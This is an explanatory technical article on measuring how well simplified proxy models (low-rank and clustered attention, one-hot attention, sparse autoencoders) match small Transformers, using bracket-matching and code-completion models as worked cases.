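# Explaining small Transformers with simplified proxy models: how well the proxies fit and where they fail

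## What a proxy model is and how its fit is measured

A proxy model is a simpler stand-in for a trained neural network, or for part of one, that runs on the same inputs. Researchers build proxies because inspecting a network's weights rarely reveals how the network arrives at its answers. A good proxy has few enough parts for a person to work out its method. The trained network under study is called the original model, and the proxy's approximation quality is how closely it matches the original model, by a stated metric on stated inputs. Researchers often take a close match as evidence that the original model uses the method they found in the proxy, but the strength of that evidence varies a lot from case to case.

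Much of this work uses small versions of the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. A small Transformer can learn tasks with exact answers, such as matching brackets, finding the largest number in a list, or adding two numbers modulo a prime. For these tasks, researchers know a correct algorithm and can generate as many test inputs as they want. Sometimes they can test every possible input. Addition modulo 113, for example, has only 12,769 input pairs.

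### How a small Transformer computes its output

A Transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, characters or digits from a fixed vocabulary, and usually predicts the next token at each position. It first looks up a vector of numbers for each token, the token embedding, and adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position, the position embedding. Training sets the values of both. Their sum is the starting value of a running total at each position, to which every later layer adds its result. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

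Attention layers move information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector $x_i$ at each position $i$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ is a score for how much position $j$ should count at position $i$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

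$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'})}$$

The sum covers only positions up to $i$, because a model that predicts the next token must not use later ones. If three positions have scores of 3, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$. The full set of weights is the head's attention pattern. The queries and keys determine which positions the head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves, so a researcher can simplify the queries and keys without changing the rest of the head.

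The other main component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. In the simplest version it multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets all negative results to zero, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome to the residual stream. With $X$ for the vectors at all positions, one layer of the network is

$$X' = X + \mathrm{Attention}(X), \qquad X'' = X' + \mathrm{MLP}(X').$$

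Most Transformers also rescale the vectors between these steps (layer normalization), which the formulas leave out. After the last layer, the network computes a logit for each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final vector with that token's learned vector. A softmax converts the logits into next-token probabilities, and the token with the highest logit is the model's top answer.

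### Kinds of proxy

Some proxies keep most of the original model and simplify one part of it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran a trained Transformer on 1,000 training sequences and collected the key and query embeddings. In one version, they used singular value decomposition (SVD), which ranks the directions in a matrix by size, and kept only the first few directions. In another, they clustered the embeddings and replaced each key and query with the nearest cluster centre. Both versions are complete networks that make their own predictions, but both depend on the sample. SVD, for example, drops a direction in which the 1,000 sequences hardly differ, even if the model needs it for other inputs.

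Friedman and colleagues also tried one-hot attention, or hard attention, a change that needs no data. It gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position, so weights of 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045 become 1, 0 and 0.

Other proxies replace the computation with a formula, a textbook algorithm or a program that a person could have written. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) approximates the logits of a modular-addition network by a weighted sum of cosines with five fitted coefficients. Researchers have also compared ordinary least squares, a textbook algorithm, with a Transformer that fits lines to example points. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates whole Transformers into a small programming language whose operations mirror attention and MLP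 layers, then deletes every part of the program that makes little difference to the output.

A proxy can also be a trained network. A transcoder, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) defines it, takes the input of an MLP layer and approximates the layer's output as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature and try to find out what it responds to. A sparse autoencoder has the same kind of dictionary but uses a few features to reconstruct its own input, which is a vector from inside the network being studied. Several of the metrics below come from work on sparse autoencoders.

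Proxy models are older than the Transformer. In the 1990s, researchers divided the internal states of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time, into cells and derived a finite automaton from the transitions between cells. Kolen (1993) warned in *Fool's Gold* that such methods can return illusory automata because of sensitivity to initial conditions and coarse measurement. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) extracted automata that exposed errors in networks with perfect test accuracy.

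### Metrics for the match

The simplest metric is the same-prediction rate, the share of $N$ inputs on which the original model and the proxy have the same top answer:

$$\text{same-prediction rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_y p(y \mid x_n) = \arg\max_y q(y \mid x_n)\right]$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities from the original model and the proxy, and the bracket is 1 when their top answers agree and 0 otherwise.

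A proxy's measured fit depends a lot on whether agreement is counted by token or by whole sequence. Suppose a proxy agrees with the original on 99% of tokens, and every sequence has 50 tokens. If the disagreements are independent, the two agree on a whole sequence with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 50%, if no sequence has more than one disagreement, to 99%, if all the disagreements fall in the same few sequences. Huang and colleagues count by sequence and call the measure match accuracy. A program matches on an input only if it gives the original's top answer at every position that training covered, and they accept a program as faithful if it matches on at least 90% of inputs. With independent errors and 50 such positions, that threshold requires agreement on about 99.8% of tokens.

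The same-prediction rate ignores everything except the top answer. Two other metrics compare the whole distribution. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the distributions are equal. It changes when $P$ and $Q$ swap places, and it is infinite if $Q$ gives zero probability to something that $P$ allows. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$:

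$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

With logarithms to base 2, the JSD lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the original model gives a closing round bracket a probability of 0.9 and a closing square bracket 0.1. One proxy gives 0.88 and 0.12, and another gives 0.6 and 0.4. Both proxies have the same top answer as the original, so the same-prediction rate doesn't distinguish them. The JSD from the original is about 0.0007 for the first proxy and 0.09 for the second, more than a hundred times as large. The KL divergence between the original and the second proxy is 0.33 bits in one direction and 0.45 in the other. The second proxy is much less confident than the original, and a small further disturbance could flip its answer.

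Attention weights also add up to one, so the JSD can compare attention patterns too, and Friedman and colleagues use it for this. In their experiments, a low JSD means that the proxy distributes its attention over the positions much as the original does. They measure agreement on the final answer separately, with the same-prediction rate.

For values that are not probabilities, such as logits or the vectors in the residual stream, the usual metric is the fraction of variance explained:

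$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $x$ is the original's value, $\hat{x}$ is the proxy's approximation, and $\bar{x}$ is the mean of $x$. A perfect proxy scores 1, one that always outputs the mean scores 0, and one that does worse than the mean scores below 0.

The metric adds up squared errors over all directions, so one high-variance direction can dominate it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an extreme case in the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, where about 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer lies along a single direction. Their sparse autoencoders reproduced that direction almost perfectly and explained 99.96% of the variance overall, but left 33% of the variance in all the other directions unexplained. If the dominant direction accounts for a share $w$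 of the variance and its error is negligible, the unexplained fraction elsewhere is about $1/(1-w)$ times the overall unexplained fraction, a factor of roughly 890 here. A variance score of 99% or more therefore means little unless one knows how the variance is distributed. Low-variance directions can also matter to the output, and Friedman and colleagues suggest that a feature may account for little variance and still be important for generalization.

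Loss recovered measures the damage that a substitute layer does to the network around it. Researchers put the substitute's output in place of the original values, let the rest of the network run, and record the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. They compare this loss with that of the intact model and with that of a model in which zeros overwrite the same values, a crude form of ablation. In the form that *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses,

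$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{proxy}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

A substitute that always outputs zeros scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. Zeros can raise the loss so much that the denominator becomes very large, and even a poor proxy then scores well. If the intact model has a loss of 2.0 and the model with zeros has a loss of 12.0, a proxy that raises the loss to 2.5 still scores 95%, although a rise of 0.5 is large for a language model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) put a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the resulting loss was what one would expect from a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They consider the compute comparison the more natural measure.

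Loss recovered compares the proxy's predictions with the correct next token and uses only the average loss of the original model's predictions. A proxy can therefore score 100% even if it predicts some tokens better than the original and others worse.

A perfect match does not guarantee an explanation either. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that a sparse autoencoder with unlimited features could reproduce every vector by giving each one its own feature, but it would then be a lookup table that teaches us nothing. They trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders and scored them on eight metrics. One design was slightly worse than its rivals on the usual reconstruction measures but substantially better at keeping separate concepts in separate features. They conclude that good reconstruction for a given number of active features is necessary but not sufficient.

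### Matching the model, solving the task and taking the same steps

A score can indicate whether the proxy matches the original model's outputs, whether it solves the task, or whether it takes the same internal steps as the original. Researchers often use "faithfulness" for both matching outputs and matching internal steps, so it helps to check which they mean each time.

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) already judged its decision trees on both fidelity (matching the network's predictions) and accuracy (solving the task). The two measures differ only on inputs where the original model is wrong, so on an easy task they nearly coincide. If the original is always right, the proxy's same-prediction rate equals its accuracy. If the original and the proxy are each right 95% of the time, they must agree on at least 90% of inputs, even if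 they never err on the same input.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how far apart they can be, with ordinary regression networks in place of Transformers. For each dataset Eshbaugh trained a network on the data, a linear model on the same data, and a linear proxy on the network's outputs. The linearity score $\lambda$ is the fraction of variance in the network's output that the linear proxy explains:

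$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x) - g(x))^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

with $f$ for the network and $g$ for the proxy. On a deliberately curved function, $x \sin x$ plus noise, the network fitted the data well and $\lambda$ was about zero, as it should be.

On a dataset of medical insurance costs, $\lambda$ was 0.92, but the linear proxy explained only 67% of the variance in the true costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model trained on the data. Some shortfall against the trained linear model was expected, because least squares already finds the linear function that fits the data best. But the shortfall was 11 percentage points, more than the 9 points that separated the network from the trained linear model. When the network's advantage is that small, a proxy that misses 8% of the variation in the network's output can easily miss everything the network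 gained over a linear model.

The housing experiment adds unfamiliar inputs. Eshbaugh trained on California homes from the middle 80% of the income distribution and tested on that range and on the two tails. The errors below are root mean squared errors in predicted house value. Where necessary, the proxy's error was calculated from the reported differences.

| Homes, by income | Linearity score | Network's error | Linear proxy's error |
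|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% (training range) | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Among the richest homes, the proxy matches the network as well as it did in the training range, but the network has become so inaccurate that the proxy is more accurate. Among the poorest homes, the match is far worse, yet the proxy's error is slightly lower than in the training range. Fidelity and accuracy moved independently in both tails. A score of 0.65 leaves about a third of the variation in the network's output unexplained, so this proxy fits loosely by the standards of the small-Transformer work. The insurance result is better evidence about proxies that fit closely.

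Test inputs in the middle range are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source as the training data, while those in the tails are out-of-distribution, meaning they differ from the training data in a known way. The fall in $\lambda$ from about 0.65 to 0.289 is a generalization gap, a drop in approximation quality between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Such gaps matter for safety because researchers hope to use proxies to anticipate unsafe behaviour in untested situations, and a proxy that stops matching the model there will mispredict its behaviour.

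Unlike fidelity, accuracy gives no information about a particular network unless someone connects it to that network. One way to do this is to use an understanding of the network's weights to prove a lower bound on the original model's accuracy on a stated input distribution.

Internal steps are harder to compare. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied the related problem of whether an open language model can serve as a proxy for a closed one. They put yes-or-no reading questions to eleven models and recorded the log-odds of the answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of yes and no. They then deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt and measured the change in log-odds. The median squared correlation across pairs of models was 0.72 for the log-odds and 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences, and models that gave the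 same answer were often influenced by different sentences.

Part of the agreement on answers came from both models being right. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4o, the squared correlation was 0.66 over all questions, but when the questions were split into two groups by correct answer, it was only 0.42 and 0.35 within the groups. Deleting sentences tests only a model's behavior, and examining attention inside the models did not settle the matter. Attention patterns were very similar among the five open models, with a median squared correlation of 0.90, but one model's attention was almost no help in predicting which deletions would change another model's answer.

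Similarity between the internal values of a proxy and the original model is weak evidence until someone shows that those values affect the output. The more direct test is to ablate a component of the original model, by removing it or overwriting its value, and check whether the output changes as the proxy predicts. Agreement on outputs cannot replace this test, because a transcoder, for example, can match a network's output through a different computation.

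## A bracket-matching Transformer with simplified attention

Friedman and colleagues trained a small Transformer to close brackets, then simplified the attention in its second layer using SVD, clustering or one-hot attention. They compared each proxy with the original on several kinds of test sentence. The SVD and clustering proxies underestimated how well the original generalizes, and the one-hot proxy slightly overestimated it. Bracket matching suits this comparison because a two-layer Transformer can implement a known algorithm for it, so researchers can work out which part of the computation a proxy has lost.

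### Dyck languages and the test sentences

A Dyck language is the set of all correctly nested strings of brackets of $k$ types. With round and square brackets, "( [ ] )" is in the language and "( [ ) ]" is not. A one-line grammar generates the whole set:

$$X \to \varepsilon \mid \langle_i\, X\, \rangle_i\, X$$

A string $X$ is either empty ($\varepsilon$) or consists of an opening bracket of some type $i$, a nested string, a closing bracket of the same type and another nested string.

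The textbook way to process such a string is to keep a stack. Each opening bracket goes on top of the stack, and each closing bracket removes the top one, which must be of the same type. The nesting depth after $t$ brackets is the size of the stack at that point:

$$d_t = (\text{opening brackets so far}) - (\text{closing brackets so far})$$

In "( [ ]", the depth is 1, then 2, then 1. The only closing bracket that can come next is ")", because "(" is the last unmatched opening bracket.

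*RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) limits the nesting depth, partly because natural languages rarely nest clauses more than three deep. Friedman and colleagues use 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. That still allows $20^{10}$ different full stacks, more than ten trillion, so a small network can't memorize what to do for each one.

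Hewitt and colleagues designed the sampling rule for the training sentences. When the stack is empty, the generator opens a bracket or ends the sentence with equal probability. At depths 1 to 9 it opens or closes a bracket with equal probability, and at depth 10 it has to close one. It picks the type of each opening bracket at random. At depth 4, for example, a perfect predictor gives the correct closing bracket a probability of 0.5 and each of the 20 opening brackets 0.025. No model can beat chance on the type of the next opening bracket, so both Hewitt and colleagues and Friedman and colleagues score only the closing brackets. Random guessing among the 20 types would be right 5% of the time.

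The trained network has two layers with one attention head each, and its vectors have 32 numbers. Friedman and colleagues sort the test sentences by structure, which is the pattern of opening and closing brackets regardless of type. For example, "( [ ] )" and "{ ( ) }" have the same structure. One test set uses structures from the training data with different bracket types. Two others use structures absent from the training data, one in short sentences and one in long ones. The last has sentences that nest more deeply than any in the training data.

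### A two-layer algorithm written by hand

*Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng et al., 2021) shows how to set the weights of a two-layer Transformer by hand so that it solves this task for any fixed maximum depth $D$. The first layer computes the depth at every position, and the second uses these depths to find the latest unmatched opening bracket.

To compute depth, a head in the first layer gives equal weight to every position so far. The value at each position is $+1$ for an opening bracket and $-1$ for a closing bracket, so the average at position $i$ is $d_i/i$. The construction treats the start token as an opening bracket, which adds 1 to every depth.

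The average alone does not identify the depth. After the start token, "(" and "[", the depths are 1, 2 and 3, but the averages are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/3. The first MLP solves this by forming two numbers, $d_i/i$ and $(D+2-d_i)/i$. Layer normalization rescales the pair to a fixed length, which cancels the division by $i$ and leaves a direction that depends only on the depth:

$$\mathbf{d}_i = (\cos\theta_i, \sin\theta_i), \qquad \theta_i = \arctan\frac{d_i}{D+2-d_i}$$

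Two positions at the same depth get the same vector $\mathbf{d}$, and the dot product of their vectors is 1. Positions at different depths have a smaller dot product. The second layer then scores position $j$ from position $i$ by

$$q_i \cdot k_j = 20D^2\, \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j + \frac{j}{n} + 2o_j$$

where $n$ is the length of the sentence and $o_j$ is 1 for an opening bracket (or the start token) and 0 for a closing one. The large first term favours positions at the current depth. The last term favours opening brackets among them, and $j/n$ breaks ties in favour of the latest.

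For example, the sentence "( [ ] )" has a maximum depth of 2, and $n$ is 6 counting the start and end tokens. The network has read "( [ ]", which ends at position 4, and has to find the bracket to close next.

| Position | Token | Depth, counting the start token | First-layer average | Second-layer score from position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 1 | 1/1 | 73.7 |
| 2 | ( | 2 | 2/2 | 82.3 |
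| 3 | [ | 3 | 3/3 | 74.1 |
| 4 | ] | 2 | 2/4 | 80.7 |

The averages at positions 2 and 4 differ, but after normalization both positions have the depth vector (0.71, 0.71). The start token and "[" are each one level away, so their dot products with position 4 are 0.89 and their scores are about eight points lower. The closing bracket at position 4 is at the right depth but doesn't get the two points given to opening brackets. The round bracket therefore has the highest score, and the second MLP uses its type to allow ")" as the next token. The MLP also allows any opening bracket, because the sentence has not reached the maximum depth.

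The second layer of this construction uses hard attention. An ordinary softmax over the scores in the table would give "(" a weight of 0.84 and "]" most of the rest. Softmax separates two opening brackets even less clearly when they are at the same depth. In "( ) [", the round bracket is already closed, but its score differs from the square bracket's only by the tie-breaking term, so softmax would give the round bracket a weight of 0.42 and the square bracket 0.58. In a sentence of 100 tokens, the two weights would be almost equal. Yao and colleagues note that softmax can approximate hard attention if the network multiplies all the scores by a large enough number.

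They also trained two-layer Transformers on 16 Dyck languages, with between 2 and 128 bracket types and maximum depths from 3 to 15. The networks predicted more than 99.9% of closing brackets correctly at training lengths. Two layers are therefore enough to learn the task in practice, but the accuracy does not show that training finds the handwritten algorithm. Attention patterns are better evidence. In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) found "virtually hard" attention in the second layer of trained networks, with each symbol attending to a single earlier symbol or to itself. Often this was the bracket on top of the stack, as in the construction, though Yao and colleagues note that the pattern becomes less regular at greater depths. Other solutions to the task also exist, and some produce quite different attention patterns.

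### How the proxies change the second layer

Friedman and colleagues changed only how the second layer selects the positions to attend to. They fitted two of the proxies, SVD and clustering, to the keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences.

The SVD proxy keeps a few directions and discards the others. If $P$ is the projection onto the kept directions, and for simplicity the same for keys and queries, each attention score splits into two parts:

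$$q_i \cdot k_j = q_i^\top P\, k_j + q_i^\top (I - P)\, k_j$$

The proxy uses only the part with $P$. Dropping the other part is harmless if it is about the same for every position $j$, because adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the softmax output. It is harmful when only the discarded directions separate the scores of two brackets. SVD cannot account for this because it doesn't measure how much each direction affects attention.

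A small component can determine where a head attends. In the construction by Yao and colleagues with a maximum depth of 10, the depth vectors of neighbouring levels have dot products between 0.986 and 0.994, compared with 1 for equal depths. The network can distinguish the levels only because it multiplies this difference of around 1% by 2,000.

The clustering proxy uses k-means to group keys and makes all the keys in a group identical, so any query gives them the same score. If brackets at depths 3 and 5 fall into one group, the proxy cannot distinguish them. The cluster centres also come only from depths in the training data. If a query is at depth 12, deeper than any in training, the proxy assigns it a centre from a shallower depth and treats it as if it were at that depth.

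One-hot attention keeps every direction in the keys and queries. It should change very little if the trained network's attention already puts almost all its weight on one position, as in the networks that Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang examined.

### Underestimating and overestimating generalization

An SVD proxy with only four directions made the same prediction as the original model nearly 100% of the time on seen structures, but clearly less often on unseen ones. The original generalized to the new structures better than the proxy did. Anyone who used the proxy to predict the original's behaviour would therefore have underestimated it, and might have concluded that the original relies on familiar bracket patterns.

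The handwritten construction needs exactly four directions. Its keys consist of two numbers for depth, one for position and one for whether the bracket opens or closes, and its queries are equally small. If the trained network had stored its information this way, a projection onto four directions would have reproduced every attention score exactly, on both familiar and unfamiliar sentences. The mismatch on unseen structures therefore shows that the network is not an exact copy of the construction, although it could still implement the same algorithm with depth encoded across more directions.

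Friedman and colleagues traced the errors to that encoding. Their simplified models preserve whether the depth is odd or even but lose its exact value. When a simplified model attends to the wrong bracket, that bracket's depth tends to differ from the correct depth by an even number.

The parity of the depth is much easier to compute than the depth itself. Depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, and the number of brackets so far is their sum. The sum and difference of two whole numbers have the same parity, so after 17 brackets the depth must be odd. A network could therefore read the parity off the position embedding without counting anything. A plot of the leading SVD directions could show odd and even depths separated, and a researcher could mistake this for evidence of a depth counter when position alone would produce the same plot.

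Matching brackets by the parity of their depth can fail, as it does on the string "( [ { } ]". The depth at the end is 1, and the correct bracket to close is "(", which also has depth 1. But "{" has depth 3 and comes later, so a head that attended to the latest opening bracket at an odd depth would attend to "{" and predict "}". The same head would be right on the shorter string "( [ ]", because the only other opening bracket is at depth 2.

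A head that uses only parity and recency fails whenever the pair it has to close contains brackets nested at least two deep. This can't happen if the pair encloses only two brackets. With four brackets inside, the head fails on one of the two possible structures, with six on four of five, and with ten on 41 of 42. A proxy that agrees with the original on nearly all closing brackets in the seen structures must therefore also retain some coarse information about depth, unless almost every pair in that test set encloses very few brackets. Coarse information is less likely to be enough in long sentences, because they contain more brackets at nearby depths of the same parity.

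The proxy with one-hot attention made the opposite kind of error. Its predictions were faithful to the original model's on both seen and unseen structures, but not on sentences with unseen depths, where the original closed only about 75% of brackets correctly and the proxy did slightly better.

One-hot attention can correct some of the original model's errors. The original averages the values at all positions, and this average can favour a different bracket type from the one at the top-scoring position. Suppose the correct round bracket has a weight of 0.4 and two square brackets have 0.3 each. The square brackets have a combined weight of 0.6, so the original may predict "]". One-hot attention gives the round bracket all the weight, so the proxy predicts ")". One-hot attention can also introduce errors if the top-scoring bracket is wrong but most of the remaining weight is on brackets of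 the right type. The proxy was slightly more accurate overall, so it must have corrected more errors than it introduced.

In the training range, the original's attention is concentrated enough that replacing soft attention with hard attention makes little difference. But a researcher who assumed this replacement was harmless would have overestimated how well the network handles nesting beyond depth 10.

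A textbook stack program would overestimate the network's accuracy at unseen depths by more than the one-hot proxy does. The program closes every bracket correctly at any depth, so its same-prediction rate with the network equals the network's accuracy. Their predictions would match almost perfectly wherever the network is almost always right, but on only about 75% of closing brackets at unseen depths. A high match in the training range is weak evidence that the network runs the stack algorithm, because any other method that solves the task would match equally well there. Unlike the program, the one-hot proxy keeps the network's keys and queries, so it can reproduce some of the network's mistakes.

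### What the gap measures

In an appendix, Friedman and colleagues tested the proxies on fresh sentences drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Almost all of these sentences had structures that were absent from the training set, and the proxies performed about the same on them as on long sentences with unseen structures. This complicates the interpretation of the SVD result as a gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs.

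So the proxies match the original less well even on ordinary in-distribution sentences than on sentences with seen structures. The sentences with seen structures are also much shorter than the fresh samples.

Familiar structures tend to be short because the number of possible structures grows rapidly with length. There are only 42 correctly nested structures with 10 brackets, and a large training set will contain all of them many times. With 20 brackets there are 16,796. With 50 brackets and a maximum depth of 10 there are about 4.5 trillion, and the sampling rule does not concentrate most of the probability on a small group of them. Even a million training sentences would cover a negligible fraction, so a new sentence of that length almost never repeats a structure from training. Selecting new sentences with familiar structures therefore yields almost only short ones.

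The comparison between seen and unseen structures therefore does not separate the effect of novelty from that of length. The same-prediction rate counts closing brackets one by one, so having more of them does not in itself lower it, but each one can be harder to get right in a long sentence. A pair in a long sentence may enclose more material, at more depths, which gives a proxy that has lost the exact depth more chances to confuse one level with another. Length alone could produce the whole drop in the rate on unseen structures.

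The test set of short sentences with unseen structures only partly separates the two explanations. The shortest structures all occur in the training data, so even among short sentences, those with unseen structures will tend to be longer.

A more direct test would be to take ordinary training sentences, including long ones, and randomly replace the bracket types while keeping the structures. If the SVD proxy matched the original model on these sentences, its failures elsewhere would be due to new structures. If it did no better on them than on fresh samples, length and complexity would be the more likely cause.

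The second outcome is more plausible given how SVD works. A projection onto four directions, fitted to many thousands of keys and queries from 1,000 sequences, has little freedom to fit the peculiarities of those sequences. It would probably do about as well on new sentences from the same source as on the sentences used to fit it. If so, the proxy was never a close match for typical training sentences, and it scored nearly 100% on the seen-structure test because that test set was unusually easy. Using more directions, or choosing them differently, might then close much of the gap.

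The one-hot attention proxy stayed faithful on long sentences with unseen structures, so length alone can't explain its failure on deeper ones. The training data has no depths above 10, which makes this an out-of-distribution failure.

The two failures call for different checks. A random held-out sample from the training distribution would have been enough to expose the weakness of the four-direction SVD proxy. One-hot attention would have looked faithful on the same sample, and its failure showed up only on sentences with deeper nesting.

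## Code-completion models with low-rank attention

The bracket sentences were artificial, and a known algorithm solves the bracket task exactly. Friedman and colleagues repeated the SVD experiment on real source code, where the next character often depends on a programmer's choice. The proxies again matched the original less well on unfamiliar inputs, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the kind of character being predicted and on which attention head the researchers simplified.

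### Agreement on familiar and unfamiliar code

The code-completion models are three Transformers trained, from different random starting weights, to predict the next character in about 202,000 Java functions. Each has four layers with four attention heads per layer, and each key and query is a vector of 64 numbers. The training functions nest brackets at most three deep. The test sets contain new Java functions within that nesting limit, Java functions with deeper nesting, and JavaScript, PHP and Go functions within the limit.

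Each proxy projects the keys and queries of a single head onto the leading SVD directions and leaves the other 15 heads unchanged. Friedman and colleagues computed the same-prediction rate only over characters that the original model predicts correctly, so the rate reflects errors that the proxy introduces but not the original's errors that the proxy corrects.

Averaged over heads, the rate was lower on the unseen languages than on Java at every number of directions tested, with p at most 0.005. Each significance test compares only three pairs of numbers, one pair per trained network. With three pairs, a p-value that low requires the standard deviation of the gap across networks to be less than about an eighth of its mean. So the gap is very consistent across training runs, though it could still be small.

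Deeper nesting in Java produced no visible gap. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the surrounding text in human-written code often reveals the type of bracket, which it can't do in a Dyck sentence. For example, a closing curly bracket usually comes on a new line after a semicolon, and a closing round bracket in the middle of a line. Their appendix supports this. On closing brackets alone, agreement was lower for deeper Java too, and the gap grew somewhat when they assigned bracket types at random and added more types.

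The kind of character also mattered in the comparison between languages. With 16 of the 64 directions kept, the gap was larger for closing brackets and for repeated words (names that had already appeared in the function) than for whitespace and Java keywords. A few nearby characters are often enough to predict a space or the end of "return". To predict a repeated name, the network has to find the right earlier position, and a slightly wrong attention pattern can lead it to a different name.

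They also tried SCAN, a synthetic dataset in which a model translates instructions such as "turn thrice" into a sequence of commands. SVD and clustering showed no visible gap when the test used a familiar verb in new combinations, but they showed a small but consistent gap when the test sequences were longer than the training sequences.

### The head that copies repeated words

Simplifying one head did far more damage than simplifying the others. With the fourth head of the fourth layer reduced to 16 directions, agreement on repeated words fell to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in unseen languages. Both the damage and the gap between languages are hard to see in an average over heads. If simplifying the other 15 heads had no effect, the average would be 98.4% in Java and 97.6% for the lowest result in unseen languages, a gap of less than one point.

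The head appears to be an induction head, a type of attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If the text contains A followed by B, and A then comes up again, the head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability of B as the next token. This takes two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. The position of B then carries the information "preceded by A".
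2. The induction head forms a query from the current token, A, and its keys reflect the copied information. The query matches the key at B, so the head attends there and copies B to the output.

*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (Song, Xu and Zhong, 2024) tracks how this mechanism forms in a network with two attention layers and no MLPs. The training sequences contained a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens that occurred twice. A one-layer network learned only which tokens were common. The two-layer network first did the same, then abruptly learned to copy, including segments of 25 tokens drawn from a different token distribution. At the same point in training, the directions the first layer writes to came to match those the second layer uses in its attention scores. An induction head can therefore generalize well beyond its training data, but only if its keys and queries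 preserve the match between tokens.

A character model needs a finer match than "preceded by A". Suppose a function contains the name "total" and the network has just read "tot" for the second time. A head that matched only the last character could not distinguish the first "t" in "total", which is followed by "o", from the second, which is followed by "a". The keys must therefore carry information about at least two preceding characters or about the position within the word. Sixteen directions plausibly retain too little of this information.

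Friedman and colleagues conclude that the discarded directions matter more to the copying mechanism in unseen languages than in Java. The drop from 75% to 61% could also occur if the projection damages the attention pattern equally in every language, but the rest of the network can predict common Java names without the head and can't do this for names in Go or PHP. The same-prediction rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations. They could be tested by comparing the head's attention patterns before and after the projection, using the JSD as in the bracket experiment. The identification of the head is also tentative because it is based on how its attention patterns look, two of which are shown as examples.

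### Variance and importance

A direction with little variance can still have a large effect on the output, as the depth vectors in the handwritten bracket algorithm showed. If a network stores a feature with amplitude $a$ and a later layer reads it with weight $w$, the effect on the output is proportional to $wa$, but the variance is proportional to $a^2$. Making the amplitude ten times smaller and the weight ten times larger leaves the output unchanged and cuts the variance by a factor of 100.

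Keys and queries in an attention head can also be rescaled without changing the attention pattern. Multiplying one coordinate of every key by ten and dividing the same coordinate of every query by ten leaves all the dot products the same. But this rescaling can move the coordinate from near the bottom of the SVD ranking to near the top, so the ranking partly reflects a choice of scale that has no effect on what the model does.

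Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed that training produces such mismatches. They gave an MLP 32 binary inputs and trained it to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network reported both with perfect accuracy on held-out data. A linear readout classified each feature from the layer before the output, so both had the same role in that layer. Yet the easy feature explained more than 50% of the layer's variance and the hard feature only about 5%.

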